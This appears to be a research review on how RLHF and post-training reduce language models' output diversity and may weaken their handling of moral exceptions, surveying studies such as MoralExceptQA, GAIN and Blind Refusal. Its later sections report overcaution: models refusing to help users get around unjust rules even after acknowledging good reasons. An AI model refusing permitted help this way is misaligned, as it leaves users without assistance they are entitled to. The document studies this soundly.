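With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Two equally useful answers that start with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent would end at about 94 and 6 per cent. The example is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because the helpfulness ratings are on a different scale from the reward.

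This bias could be especially bad for exceptions, because the right answer to an exception is often unusual. In the earlier example, the warning started at 1 per cent and needed a lead of 0.46 to overtake secrecy. With α = 0.57, it needs a lead in real usefulness of about 3.1, large enough that 96 per cent of unbiased raters would choose it. However, typicality depends on the prompt. A pretrained model that recognises the threat might already assign the highest probability to a warning, in which case the bias would favour the exception.

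More data wouldn't remove the bias, since extra raters would presumably share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, but also reports that fine-tuning on demonstrations can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. So post-training doesn't necessarily make answers more uniform.

### A separate optimum for every prompt

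None of this shows that training on common prompts destroys the right answer to a rare one. Over all prompts, the objective is

Σ_x μ(x) {E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))},

where μ(x) is how often prompt x occurs in training. If the assistant could choose its answers to each prompt independently, each term in the sum could reach its maximum without affecting the others. The weight μ(x) multiplies the whole term, so it has no effect on where the maximum lies. A prompt that makes up one in 10,000 has the same optimum as it would have if it made up half the data.

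An assistant could therefore give the same reply to every routine request about case notes and still always tell the counsellor to warn the woman. Every prompt has its own optimum unless μ(x) = 0, in which case the objective does not depend on that prompt.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this same idealised problem. A trait becomes more common in the answers to a prompt if it is overrepresented among the high-scoring answers to that prompt. Whether a trait becomes more common in replies to the counsellor therefore depends on how the reward model scores replies to her, not on its scores for other people's requests.

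A real assistant's answers to different prompts aren't independent, because the same weights produce all of them. If concentrating the answers to common prompts makes an assistant worse at handling rare exceptions, it most likely does so through these shared weights.

### How shared weights could spread the damage

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a way to measure the effect. Let p(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly, and let ∇p(x) be the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. For two prompts, they define

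κ(x, x′) = ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′).

A small step that improves the answer to x changes p(x′) by the step size times κ. Training on one prompt therefore improves the answer to the other when κ is positive and worsens it when κ is negative.

When the counsellor's prompt is rare, a very slight conflict with the ordinary prompts is enough to cancel its push. If hers is one prompt in 10,000 and the rest are ordinary requests about case notes, this happens when the average κ between those requests and her prompt is negative and, in magnitude, about 1/10,000 of the κ of her prompt with itself.

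The measure is symmetric, so practice on the exception harms ordinary prompts whenever practice on ordinary prompts harms the exception. Barakat and colleagues studied a case of this in mathematics and coding. Some developers train a model to succeed at least once in k attempts, which multiplies each prompt's contribution to the training update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of getting that prompt right in one attempt. For k = 10, a prompt that the model gets right 1 per cent of the time has a weight of about 9, and one it gets right half the time has a weight of about 0.02. For any single prompt, training for this objective changes the model in the same direction as training for ordinary accuracy. But when training on the heavily weighted hard prompts harms performance on the others, average accuracy on a single attempt can fall. A developer who gave moral exceptions a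 very large weight could likewise make the assistant worse at keeping ordinary confidences.

The best direct evidence of damage comes from mathematics. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on about 40,000 problems, rewarding correct answers. They also tracked correct solutions that the original model had written to problems outside the current training batch. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of those solutions.

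One of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 11.6 to 29.4 per cent on a set of science and mathematics problems when it had one attempt at each. But with 256 attempts at each, the share it solved at least once fell from 66.9 to 60.7 per cent. It improved most on problems that the original model already tended to solve, and tended to get worse on problems with unlikely correct solutions.

Training on common cases can change how a model handles less common ones, as happened in this family of models. The original models solved some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so training made the models use it increasingly often. They also switched to it on the science and mathematics test, where code had originally worked better. An assistant that learned discretion from ordinary case notes might similarly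 apply it to the counsellor's request.

Training can also miss rare correct answers because the model learns only from answers it produces. If the assistant warns 1 per cent of the time and training samples eight replies to the counsellor's prompt, there is a 92 per cent chance that none of them is a warning. If all eight then get the same low score, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Neither the KL penalty nor clipping, a common limit on how far each update can move the model, prevented the losses. Clipping kept changes within bounds on the training batch, but changes on other problems increasingly exceeded them. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the losses by training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and by penalising the model for forgetting the original model's solutions. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.4 per cent with one attempt and 71.7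 per cent with 256.

Interference can sometimes help. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained on several subjects with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems. The mixed training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on three. Training on one moral case could also help with another. For example, practice on a doctor's duty to warn may well improve the model's answer to a counsellor.

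Training can have widespread effects that the loss does not reveal. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to rank descriptions of driving behaviour by how serious their consequences were. The model picked the best option in 99.5 per cent of 600 new lists, but when asked to write, it mostly repeated a single meaningless token.

The cause was a shift in the model's internal state just before it chose each token. The shift had nearly the same direction for every prompt, with a typical similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical. It also lowered the scores of good and bad answers by similar amounts. Because the loss depended only on the difference between those scores, it barely changed.

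The same kind of collapse appeared in 14 of the 17 model families tested. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but the model could still write normally. Li and colleagues studied a collapse of vocabulary, and such a uniform shift might not affect moral advice. Still, their experiments show that preference training also changes a model's behavior on prompts it wasn't trained on.

To test whether RLHF weakens moral exceptions in this way, a researcher could train one copy of a model with RLHF only on ordinary case notes and track how likely it is to give a warning in reply to the counsellor. For comparison, a second copy would be trained for just as long on unrelated tasks, such as recipes. If the warning became much less likely only in the first copy, training on ordinary cases would be the cause. A drop in both copies would have a more general cause.

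### What the proposed fixes restore

Several fixes follow from the formula for the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored rewards, which remove the advantage that likely answers have over equally good but unlikely ones. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the likeliest good answer under the reference model. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

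r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

Answers with a lower probability under the reference model, π_ref(y), get a larger bonus. At the optimum, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good answer has the same probability. In the task with 1s and 2s, many runs kept a nearly even mixture of the two.

They also trained a small chat model on real users' requests. On a test of creative questions, the better of two versions gave about 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per question, compared with 4.0 for the original model and 3.9 to 4.0 for standard methods. Its answers also scored higher than the standard methods' on a separate reward model. But they were still less varied than the original model's by a measure based on meaning.

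This method restores unlikely answers only if the assistant produces them during training and the reward model scores them above the threshold. It could make a high-scoring but rare warning more likely. But if advice to keep quiet also scores above the threshold, the method makes the two equally likely, even if the warning scores higher.

Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, is aimed at minority views. It starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards variety, measured by the entropy of the assistant's answers, and it favours answers that are likely under the reference model. The method gives each job its own weight. If w is the weight on variety and β the weight on the reference model, the optimum for two answers becomes

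π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/w) p(y)^(1/w).

With w = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a 60/40 split among raters gives a 60/40 split in the answers. Slocum and colleagues got the best results at a setting between this and standard training, because too much variety lowered quality. Their method gave better combinations of variety and quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make word choices more random. Models trained with it also solved more hard mathematics problems when given many attempts, though standard training did better on easy and medium ones.

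Xiao and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. On its own, this reward made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, so they applied it only to text that is plausible under the reference model. By their measure, the restricted version brought the assistant's preferences 29 to 41 per cent closer to the reward model's. Either method could make the nurses' position appear more often in the case of the patient who refuses consent, but it could also bring back the raters' mistakes in the counsellor's case.

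Zhang and colleagues change the prompt, not the model's weights. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. Even a model that always gives its most typical reply may then give a typical list, which contains several different jokes. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. When asked directly to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet mostly chose from a few, such as California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities it listed closely matched how often each state appears in a large set of training text.

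Other studies partly support this. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that the distributions models state tend to be closer to people's real behaviour than the distributions of their answers when asked the same question many times. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers in one prompt works about as well, so the stated probabilities may add little variety. The method also needs a capable model. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave every answer on its list a probability of zero in 46 of 100 tasks.

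Developers can also train models to give several answers at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) did this for medical and general questions. The method recovered correct alternatives that standard training missed, although standard training still gave the best single answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained one model with a standard mode and a diverse mode, but what the model could produce at the start limits the variety of its answers.

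A counsellor who asks the assistant whether to give a warning or stay silent needs one sound reply, because a list of five would leave that choice to her. Such a list may be more useful to a developer. If the assistant always advises silence when asked directly but includes the warning among five possible replies, it can still produce the exception. The developer would then need to check whether the assistant also rates the warning as right, since a request for variety can bring out answers that a model would otherwise rate as wrong.

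## How much diversity post-training removes, and whether values go with it

The formula for the optimum predicts that post-training will make a model's answers more alike, but it doesn't predict how much variety a real model loses or whether different values disappear along with different wordings. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied but, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found no meaningful difference when the model followed general instructions. Later studies disagreed about which stage caused the loss, with some tracing it to demonstrations and others to DPO or the reward step.

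### Thirteen copies of one model

Settling that question requires a copy of the model from every training stage, which few developers release. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, its open model family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 copies of the 7-billion-parameter version. One is the pretrained base model. Three come from successive stages of the Think line, which reasons before it answers, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training on demonstrations or preference pairs.

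Each copy answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks. These included school mathematics, code, summaries, stories and PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. The researchers then measured variety in four ways. One measure counts distinct words and phrases, and another uses a classifier to check whether pairs of answers contradict each other. The main measure, semantic diversity, turns each answer i into a vector e_i that represents its meaning and averages the distance between pairs:

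D = average over all pairs of [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)].

D is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing. The fourth measure converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers.

The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning (demonstrations) | DPO (preference pairs) | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
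|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

By the end of either full line, the 16 answers amounted to about 1.8 different ones, compared with 3.4 for the base model.

Most of Think's loss came before its training used any rewards or preferences, so the RLHF objective can't have caused it. The demonstrations are the likelier cause, because two similar models wrote all 2.3 million of them, and a model that imitates those two will sound like them. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity, and used demonstrations from a wider range of sources. It regained about two-fifths of the lost diversity, ending that stage 38 per cent below the base model. DPO then removed much of what it had regained. Earlier studies may have disagreed because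 a stage can only remove diversity that the previous stages have left.

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied answers to use more than two teachers. That seems sensible, but broader demonstrations may only postpone the loss of diversity, since the two lines ended up with nearly the same diversity. Skipping both stages isn't attractive either, because the RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

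Think's stories became less varied in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even as their score for varied words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who counted distinct phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied. Switching off Think's reasoning didn't restore the variety, so the narrowing is in the weights and isn't caused by reasoning before writing.

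### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated D twice, once over all 16 answers (D_all) and once over the correct ones only (D_correct). The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is then

(fall in D_correct) / (fall in D_all).

This share would be zero if training had removed only wrong answers and left the correct ones as varied as before. It was under 10 per cent on one set of coding problems, 38 per cent on another, between 57 and 64 per cent in mathematics, and 83 per cent on instructions with strict formatting rules. Post-training therefore removes both errors and good alternatives, in proportions that depend on the task.

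Nobody can do this calculation for PRISM, because its questions have no answer key. Think lost 78 per cent of its semantic diversity there, one of its largest losses on any task. Some of what disappeared could be rambling or irrelevant text, since a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to the base model's more than 80 per cent of the time. Think's answers to PRISM prompts still contradicted one another on balance, though Instruct's no longer did. Think's answers may still represent different sides of contested questions, or they may just be inconsistent. The measures can't distinguish between these possibilities or identify which views disappeared.

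The same study has a result more relevant to exceptions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Every model was less accurate when the researchers took the most frequent of 16 answers than when they took its single best guess. Repeated sampling helps when errors are scattered and the right answer recurs, but here the models kept repeating the misconception. If an assistant tends to advise secrecy in the counsellor's case, taking its most frequent answer would only make the wrong advice look better supported.

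### Whose values are missing

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured which values finished models leave out, using two broad dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional, often religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The answers were written to reflect either end of a dimension of values or a balance between the two. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive.

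The models' scores matched only 41 per cent of human preference scores, and the real overlap could be smaller, because this figure includes everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions, even people much more secular than any of the models. However, the two dimensions are very broad. The comparison is also between models and people, so it doesn't show that post-training removed the missing values. The base models might have leaned the same way.

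This narrowness matters for later training because developers usually use models like these to generate the answers that raters compare. In a set of four sampled answers, the average model included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one that emphasised security 30 per cent of the time, so raters who prefer such answers often can't choose one. Standard training methods failed to learn these preferences even from PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models.

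When the researchers prompted one model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the two figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent, and the same training methods could then learn all four kinds of preference. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons from the five countries.

The same thing could happen with a moral exception. Suppose the counsellor's request reaches a rater, but both sampled replies help her keep the threat secret. The rater will pick the better-written one, and the pair will train the reward model to score well-written cover-ups higher. Counting the prompts that contain an exception would not reveal this problem, because the data includes the prompt but not the right answer.

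### Studies that found less narrowing

Other results are more reassuring. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared five small model families before and after alignment. They asked the models for arguments about everyday dilemmas and public issues and grouped the arguments by the value each one appealed to. They then compressed each group with an ordinary file-compression program, since repetitive text compresses more. The compression ratios barely changed after alignment, and Nair and Wang concluded that alignment can preserve nuanced perspectives.

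It isn't clear that this contradicts the Olmo results. Nair and Wang's prompt asked for several different arguments at once, which may have brought back lost variety, as Verbalized Sampling does. They also pooled arguments from many scenarios, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. A compression program detects repeated wording, and Olmo 3 kept its variety of wording while its meanings converged. Nair and Wang's study does show that an aligned model can still produce a range of arguments for a value when asked.

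*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more uniform than people are. On opinion surveys, three of four small chat models were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied.

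The loss of diversity was also reversible. With more than about 3,000 human survey answers to learn from, all four models came within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. With fewer answers, the one model that had started near the human level became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, before it recovered. This repair also requires a good sample of the target answers, which a developer won't have for an overlooked exception.

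### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer may still contain information about other answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But it gave the right percentages when they asked it to describe the distribution.

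The gap also appeared on real opinion surveys, a harder test than copying back two numbers from a prompt. The researchers gave the model 100 personas based on survey respondents and pooled its answers. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real distribution, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Asking the model for the overall distribution instead reduced the error to 0.22.

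In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the sampling error on simple made-up distributions rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. More training alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because a Qwen model with extensive further pretraining on code sampled about as well as its base, while the version trained to follow instructions did far worse. Jang and colleagues therefore link the increased error to instruction training in particular, though none of the base models sampled reliably either.

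This suggests that an absent answer is often still available. In the steering experiments, the damage seems to go deeper.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

An assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch when a user mentions being vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether training a model toward one default makes it worse at switching. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individual choice versus loyalty to the group. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open.

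For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one toward each end, using multiple-choice questions. They held out all the questions about work and family, along with a third of the rest, and tested each copy on these at intervals. To find its default answer, they asked each question neutrally. To test steerability, they firmly told the copy to follow one side and then the other, and counted the question as steerable only if the copy obeyed both times. To test recognition, they described one side's principle and asked which option matched it.

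The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. The last column shows the effect of a repair described below.

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised both sides' options | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The damage was just as bad on work and family, topics their training had not covered. The models had evidently learned to favour a value in general, not just the answers to particular questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern, as did models trained with DPO and RLHF.

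When a model was told to choose as the other side would and failed, it usually also failed to identify which option that side would choose. On a smaller group of questions, it identified the option correctly but still didn't choose it when told to. Most failures therefore look like confusion about what the other view requires, and only a few look like refusal.

These figures overstate the damage to ordinary conversation. On nearly every multiple-choice question, the trained models couldn't switch sides when instructed, but in their own words they could still argue for the side they weren't trained on, only less strongly. A judge model scored these written answers on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the untrained side. When the models were told to take that side, their average score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after.

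The link between steering and recognition also weakened on a second dataset. On survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, one-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent but raised recognition from 13 to 33 per cent. The model recognised these positions poorly to begin with, so its recognition could not have fallen much. Still, lost recognition probably doesn't explain every failure of steering.

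Stronger training also made the models harder to steer. In the DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the models nearly always chose the trained side by default at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a KL weight β of 2 and fell below 25 per cent with a β of 0.05. A developer could apparently use a higher β to get the same default while losing much less steerability. In the RLHF runs, the loss of steerability in free text depended more on how long training lasted than on β.

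Adding some disagreement to the preference data did little to preserve diversity. When a quarter of the labels favoured the minority side, the reward models still scored the majority side higher on most questions. At the strongest RLHF setting, the assistant chose the majority side 93 per cent of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45 per cent of the labels favouring the minority side, it still chose the majority side 70 per cent of the time.

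### Two ways to restore the other side

The repair in the table was further training on recognition questions alone. The researchers showed the damaged Llama models a principle and two options, and trained them to pick the option that matched, without ever asking them to adopt the principle. After a small number of updates, steerability on unseen questions passed 90 per cent, and by the end it was higher than before the one-sided training. Similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may explain some of this gain, but the models also followed instructions better in free text, at least among answers that made sense. So little training could hardly have brought back the other perspective unless it was still recoverable from the weights.

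The researchers' other method changes the objective itself. The developer chooses a target distribution q over stances, such as 60 per cent for one side and 40 per cent for the other, and adds a penalty when the distribution p of stances in the assistant's answers departs from it:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − γ KL(p ‖ q).

For a single prompt, the optimal share of each stance s is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) q(s)^α, where α = γ/(β + γ)

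and p_RLHF is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. Within each stance, the answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them, so the reward still selects the better-written arguments for each side.

In the earlier example, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 turned a 60/40 split among raters into a 98/2 split among answers. With a 60/40 target, the majority's share would be about 90 per cent at γ = 0.1 and about 68 per cent at γ = 0.9. The penalty also limits the amplification even as β approaches zero. The majority's share at γ = 0.9 would then reach only about 70 per cent, whereas ordinary RLHF would eliminate the minority's answer.

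Estimating p for each prompt would take many samples, so the practical version, stance-distribution matching, pools stances across all the prompts that involve a given dimension. A judge model picks out those prompts and rates each answer's stance. In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded one end of one dimension and set a target for another. The default moved towards the rewarded end, from 43 to 97 per cent in one run and from 82 to 91 per cent in the other. On the second dimension, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. The method partly worked, but did less well where the two dimensions overlapped.

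Pooling is reasonable for cultural values, where the aim is to give each view a fair share of attention overall, but it would be a poor way to protect a moral exception. Suppose the assistant's target is to advise disclosure in one out of 10,000 conversations about case notes. It could meet that target by advising the counsellor to disclose a harmless client's secret and helping the counsellor hide the threat.

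### From cultural defaults to moral exceptions

The steering experiments bear more directly on the hypothesis about exceptions than the measurements of variety do. To handle an exception, a model must let something in the prompt override a strong default, and these experiments show that training can weaken that ability. They also show the damage spreading to subjects outside the training data. If thousands of ordinary case notes taught an assistant to favour discretion as a general value, it might apply that value to the counsellor's case, even though nobody had rewarded it for hiding a threat.

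But in every question the researchers used, both options were reasonable. When a model wrongly favours a detailed itinerary in a new situation, there is no strong evidence against that choice. In the counsellor's case, pretraining has presumably given the model a lot of evidence that saving a life comes first, which might stop the default from spreading to that case. Nobody has tested whether one-sided training spreads to questions where the trained side is plainly wrong.

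The experiments also don't test the effect of rarity. In the runs with disagreement, the researchers flipped the labels on randomly chosen questions, so nothing in a question indicated whether its label had been flipped. A moral exception does have an identifying feature, in this case the threat. A model may well learn to respond to a reliable feature in 1 per cent of its training questions even though it ignores random disagreement in 25 per cent of them. A much more direct test of the hypothesis would change the labels only on questions with a particular feature, then make that feature rarer.

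Recognition training would also be of limited use to the counsellor, because it mostly did not change the models' defaults and her prompt names no principle to follow. An assistant trained this way might correctly identify the reply that a duty to warn requires, but still help her keep the secret because she never asked about that duty.

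## Direct tests of moral exceptions

In the steering experiments, both options were always reasonable. Testing a moral exception requires cases where one answer is right, or at least accepted by most people. A model can get these cases wrong in two ways. In a missed permission, it follows a rule that should give way, like a guard who makes an ambulance wait at a barrier. In a missed prohibition, it allows something that is usually harmless but wrong in this case, like a shop assistant who sells a kitchen knife to a customer who has just named the person he plans to stab. A false exception is a different mistake, in which the model breaks a rule in an ordinary case where the rule holds.

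An assistant can miss two kinds of exception in the counsellor's case. Confidentiality should give way, so an assistant that tells her to stay silent has missed an exception that permits her to speak. Assistants are usually right to help a counsellor word her notes discreetly, but one that does so here has missed an exception that forbids it.

A model usually refuses a request when it misses a permission and complies when it misses a prohibition. Most published tests measure missed permissions, so a developer who responded to them by training an assistant to refuse less might make the assistant more willing to help hide the threat.

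### Queues, property and a swimming pool

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, introduced the task with a set of 148 short cases called MoralExceptQA. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts it with earlier tests of models' average moral judgement, because it tests whether they know when to bend a rule. The cases come from psychology experiments on three rules:

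- Don't jump the queue. Of the people asked, 88 per cent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5 per cent would let a traveller do so whose flight leaves in three hours.
- Don't interfere with other people's property. Only 3 per cent thought a man called Hank could break all his neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars. But 87 per cent thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger would otherwise kill his son.
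- Don't cannonball into the pool. The researchers invented this rule for an imaginary summer camp, where it protects children's art from splashes or an art class from noise. If a bee is attacking a child, 70 per cent would let her jump in.

The 148 cases systematically vary a few facts, such as whether the act defeats the rule's purpose, who gains from it and who loses. In 58 of them, most people said breaking the rule was acceptable, so these count as exceptions.

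Jin and colleagues reported each model's accuracy and its "conservativity", the share of its errors that came from sticking to the rule. Together, these figures show roughly how many real exceptions each model recognised and how many false ones it made.

| Method | Accuracy | Exceptions recognised (of 58) | False exceptions (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the rule | 61% | 0 | 0 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 64% | 6 | 1 |
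| Delphi++ | 62% | 15 | 13 |
| InstructGPT with guiding questions | 66% | 24 | 17 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 39% | 58 | 90 |

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and Delphi++ was trained on about 1.9 million moral judgements. The first four methods have nearly the same accuracy, but their exception recall ranges from zero to about 42 per cent. ALBERT, an older language model, had perfect recall only because it allowed everything.

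InstructGPT recognised roughly four times as many exceptions when the guiding questions had it consider the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before giving a verdict. Some of the gain came from a greater tendency to permit rule-breaking, since false exceptions also rose from about 1 to 17. But the model evidently had some relevant knowledge that it didn't use when asked directly. In 79 per cent of the explanations for its direct answers, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. It did worse than chance at judging whether an act fitted the rule's purpose.

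### Newer models

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the same cases to 13 open-weight models, and they have since updated the study with models released in 2026. They report weighted F1, which combines performance on permissible and impermissible cases in proportion to the number of each. Always following the rule would score 0.46, and InstructGPT scored 0.54 when asked directly. In English, the 13 models averaged 0.72, and the best two reached 0.86.

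Models have improved a lot, but unevenly. The four sizes of Qwen 3.5, from smallest to largest, scored 0.86, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.86. With only 148 cases, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the 23-point gap between the highest and lowest scores almost certainly isn't. Farid and colleagues don't report conservativity, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors are missed permissions or false exceptions. The cases have been public since 2022, so newer models may have trained on them.

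*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) is a newer test with 1,200 business scenarios in which a company policy conflicts with a company goal. In one, a large client threatens to leave unless the company builds a custom feature that policy forbids. The model can comply with the policy, make an exception, or pass the decision to a superior. Without added pressure, people complied 72 per cent of the time and made an exception 11 per cent.

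GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss followed the rules about as often as people did. But Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 made an exception in 68 to 76 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 mini escalated 80 per cent of its decisions. So some post-trained models break rules far more often than people do, at least when the prompt states a business goal that conflicts with the rule.

The models' reasons for breaking rules also differ from people's. When an exception would earn the employee a bonus or a promotion, people made exceptions nearly twice as often (20 per cent), while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss almost never did (4 per cent at most). Under various kinds of pressure, GPT-5 mostly chose to ask a superior. That would be a reasonable response in the counsellor's case if her supervisor read the notes before Saturday.

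These scenarios have no right answer, though. Agreement between people was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that differs from the majority may just hold a minority view, so the results can show that it tends to keep or break rules but can't show that it failed to learn an exception.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

The largest test of missed permissions is *Blind Refusal*, by the philosophers Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Seth Lazar. They tested whether models help users get round rules that don't deserve obedience. Their 1,290 cases include a control group, in which the rule is just and the model should refuse, and four families of "defeated" rule:

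- The authority is illegitimate, for example because it seized power or exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The content of the rule is defective, for example because it is arbitrary or obsolete.
- The rule is sound, but someone applies it unfairly, such as retroactively or only to certain people.
- The rule is valid and fairly applied, but the user has a compelling reason to break it, such as an emergency or a conscientious objection.

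Only the last family consists of exceptions in the sense used here. In the other three, the problem is the rule itself or how someone imposes it. The researchers paired all four with each of 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, schools, religious groups and families.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the cases as informal requests for help. Automated checks rejected any case where the rule wasn't obviously unjust, or where the user's plan gave a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. The researchers gave the remaining cases to 18 model configurations from seven families, with no system prompt (the instructions that a business using a model normally supplies). GPT-5.4 judged whether each response gave the user practical help getting around the rule.

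When the rule was defeated, the models helped users get around it in 24.6 per cent of 19,430 responses and refused in the rest. When the rule was just, they helped 4.2 per cent of the time, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9 per cent) and least often when the user had a justified exception (22.7 per cent).

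The models also differed widely. A small version of GPT-5.4 helped against 7.7 per cent of the defeated rules and Grok 4 against 58 per cent, but Grok 4 also helped against 33.5 per cent of the just ones. Odds give a fairer comparison because they account for a model's general willingness to help. Across all the models, the odds of helping were about 7.4 times as high for defeated rules as for just rules. Grok 4 was more permissive than the average model but worse at telling the two kinds of rule apart, with odds only 2.7 times as high for defeated rules. According to the paper, Claude and Gemini considered a rule's legitimacy more consistently than the others, but no model helped often against defeated rules and rarely against just ones.

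### Recognising a good reason and refusing anyway

In 57.5 per cent of the responses about defeated rules, the model discussed whether the user's reason undermined the rule, compared with only 4.5 per cent of the responses about just rules. But the model often refused to help even when it discussed the reason, and 56.5 per cent of the refusals included such a discussion.

Of the four ways to lose an exception, this looks most like recognising it without acting on it. But the judge applied a loose standard, which counted a model as having discussed the user's reason even if it considered the reason and rejected it. Two human reviewers found that the judge reported such discussion too often, so the true figure is probably lower than 57.5 per cent. They nearly always agreed when it reported none. In at least two-fifths of the responses, then, the model never considered the reason, and the test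 can't show whether it lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

The researchers suspect that safety training overwrote an earlier willingness to help, but they couldn't check this because they tested only finished models. Reasoning before answering didn't make the main GPT-5.4 model more likely to help. It helped in 9.7 per cent of the cases involving defeated rules when it reasoned first and 9.9 per cent when it didn't.

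These situations are also probably not rare in training data. The researchers based their categories partly on a large collection of real requests from online forums, where people often ask how to get round an employer's or a housing association's rules. Web text used for training presumably includes many such exchanges. A broad tendency to refuse help with rule-breaking, learned in post-training, could explain the refusals even if the training data had plenty of examples.

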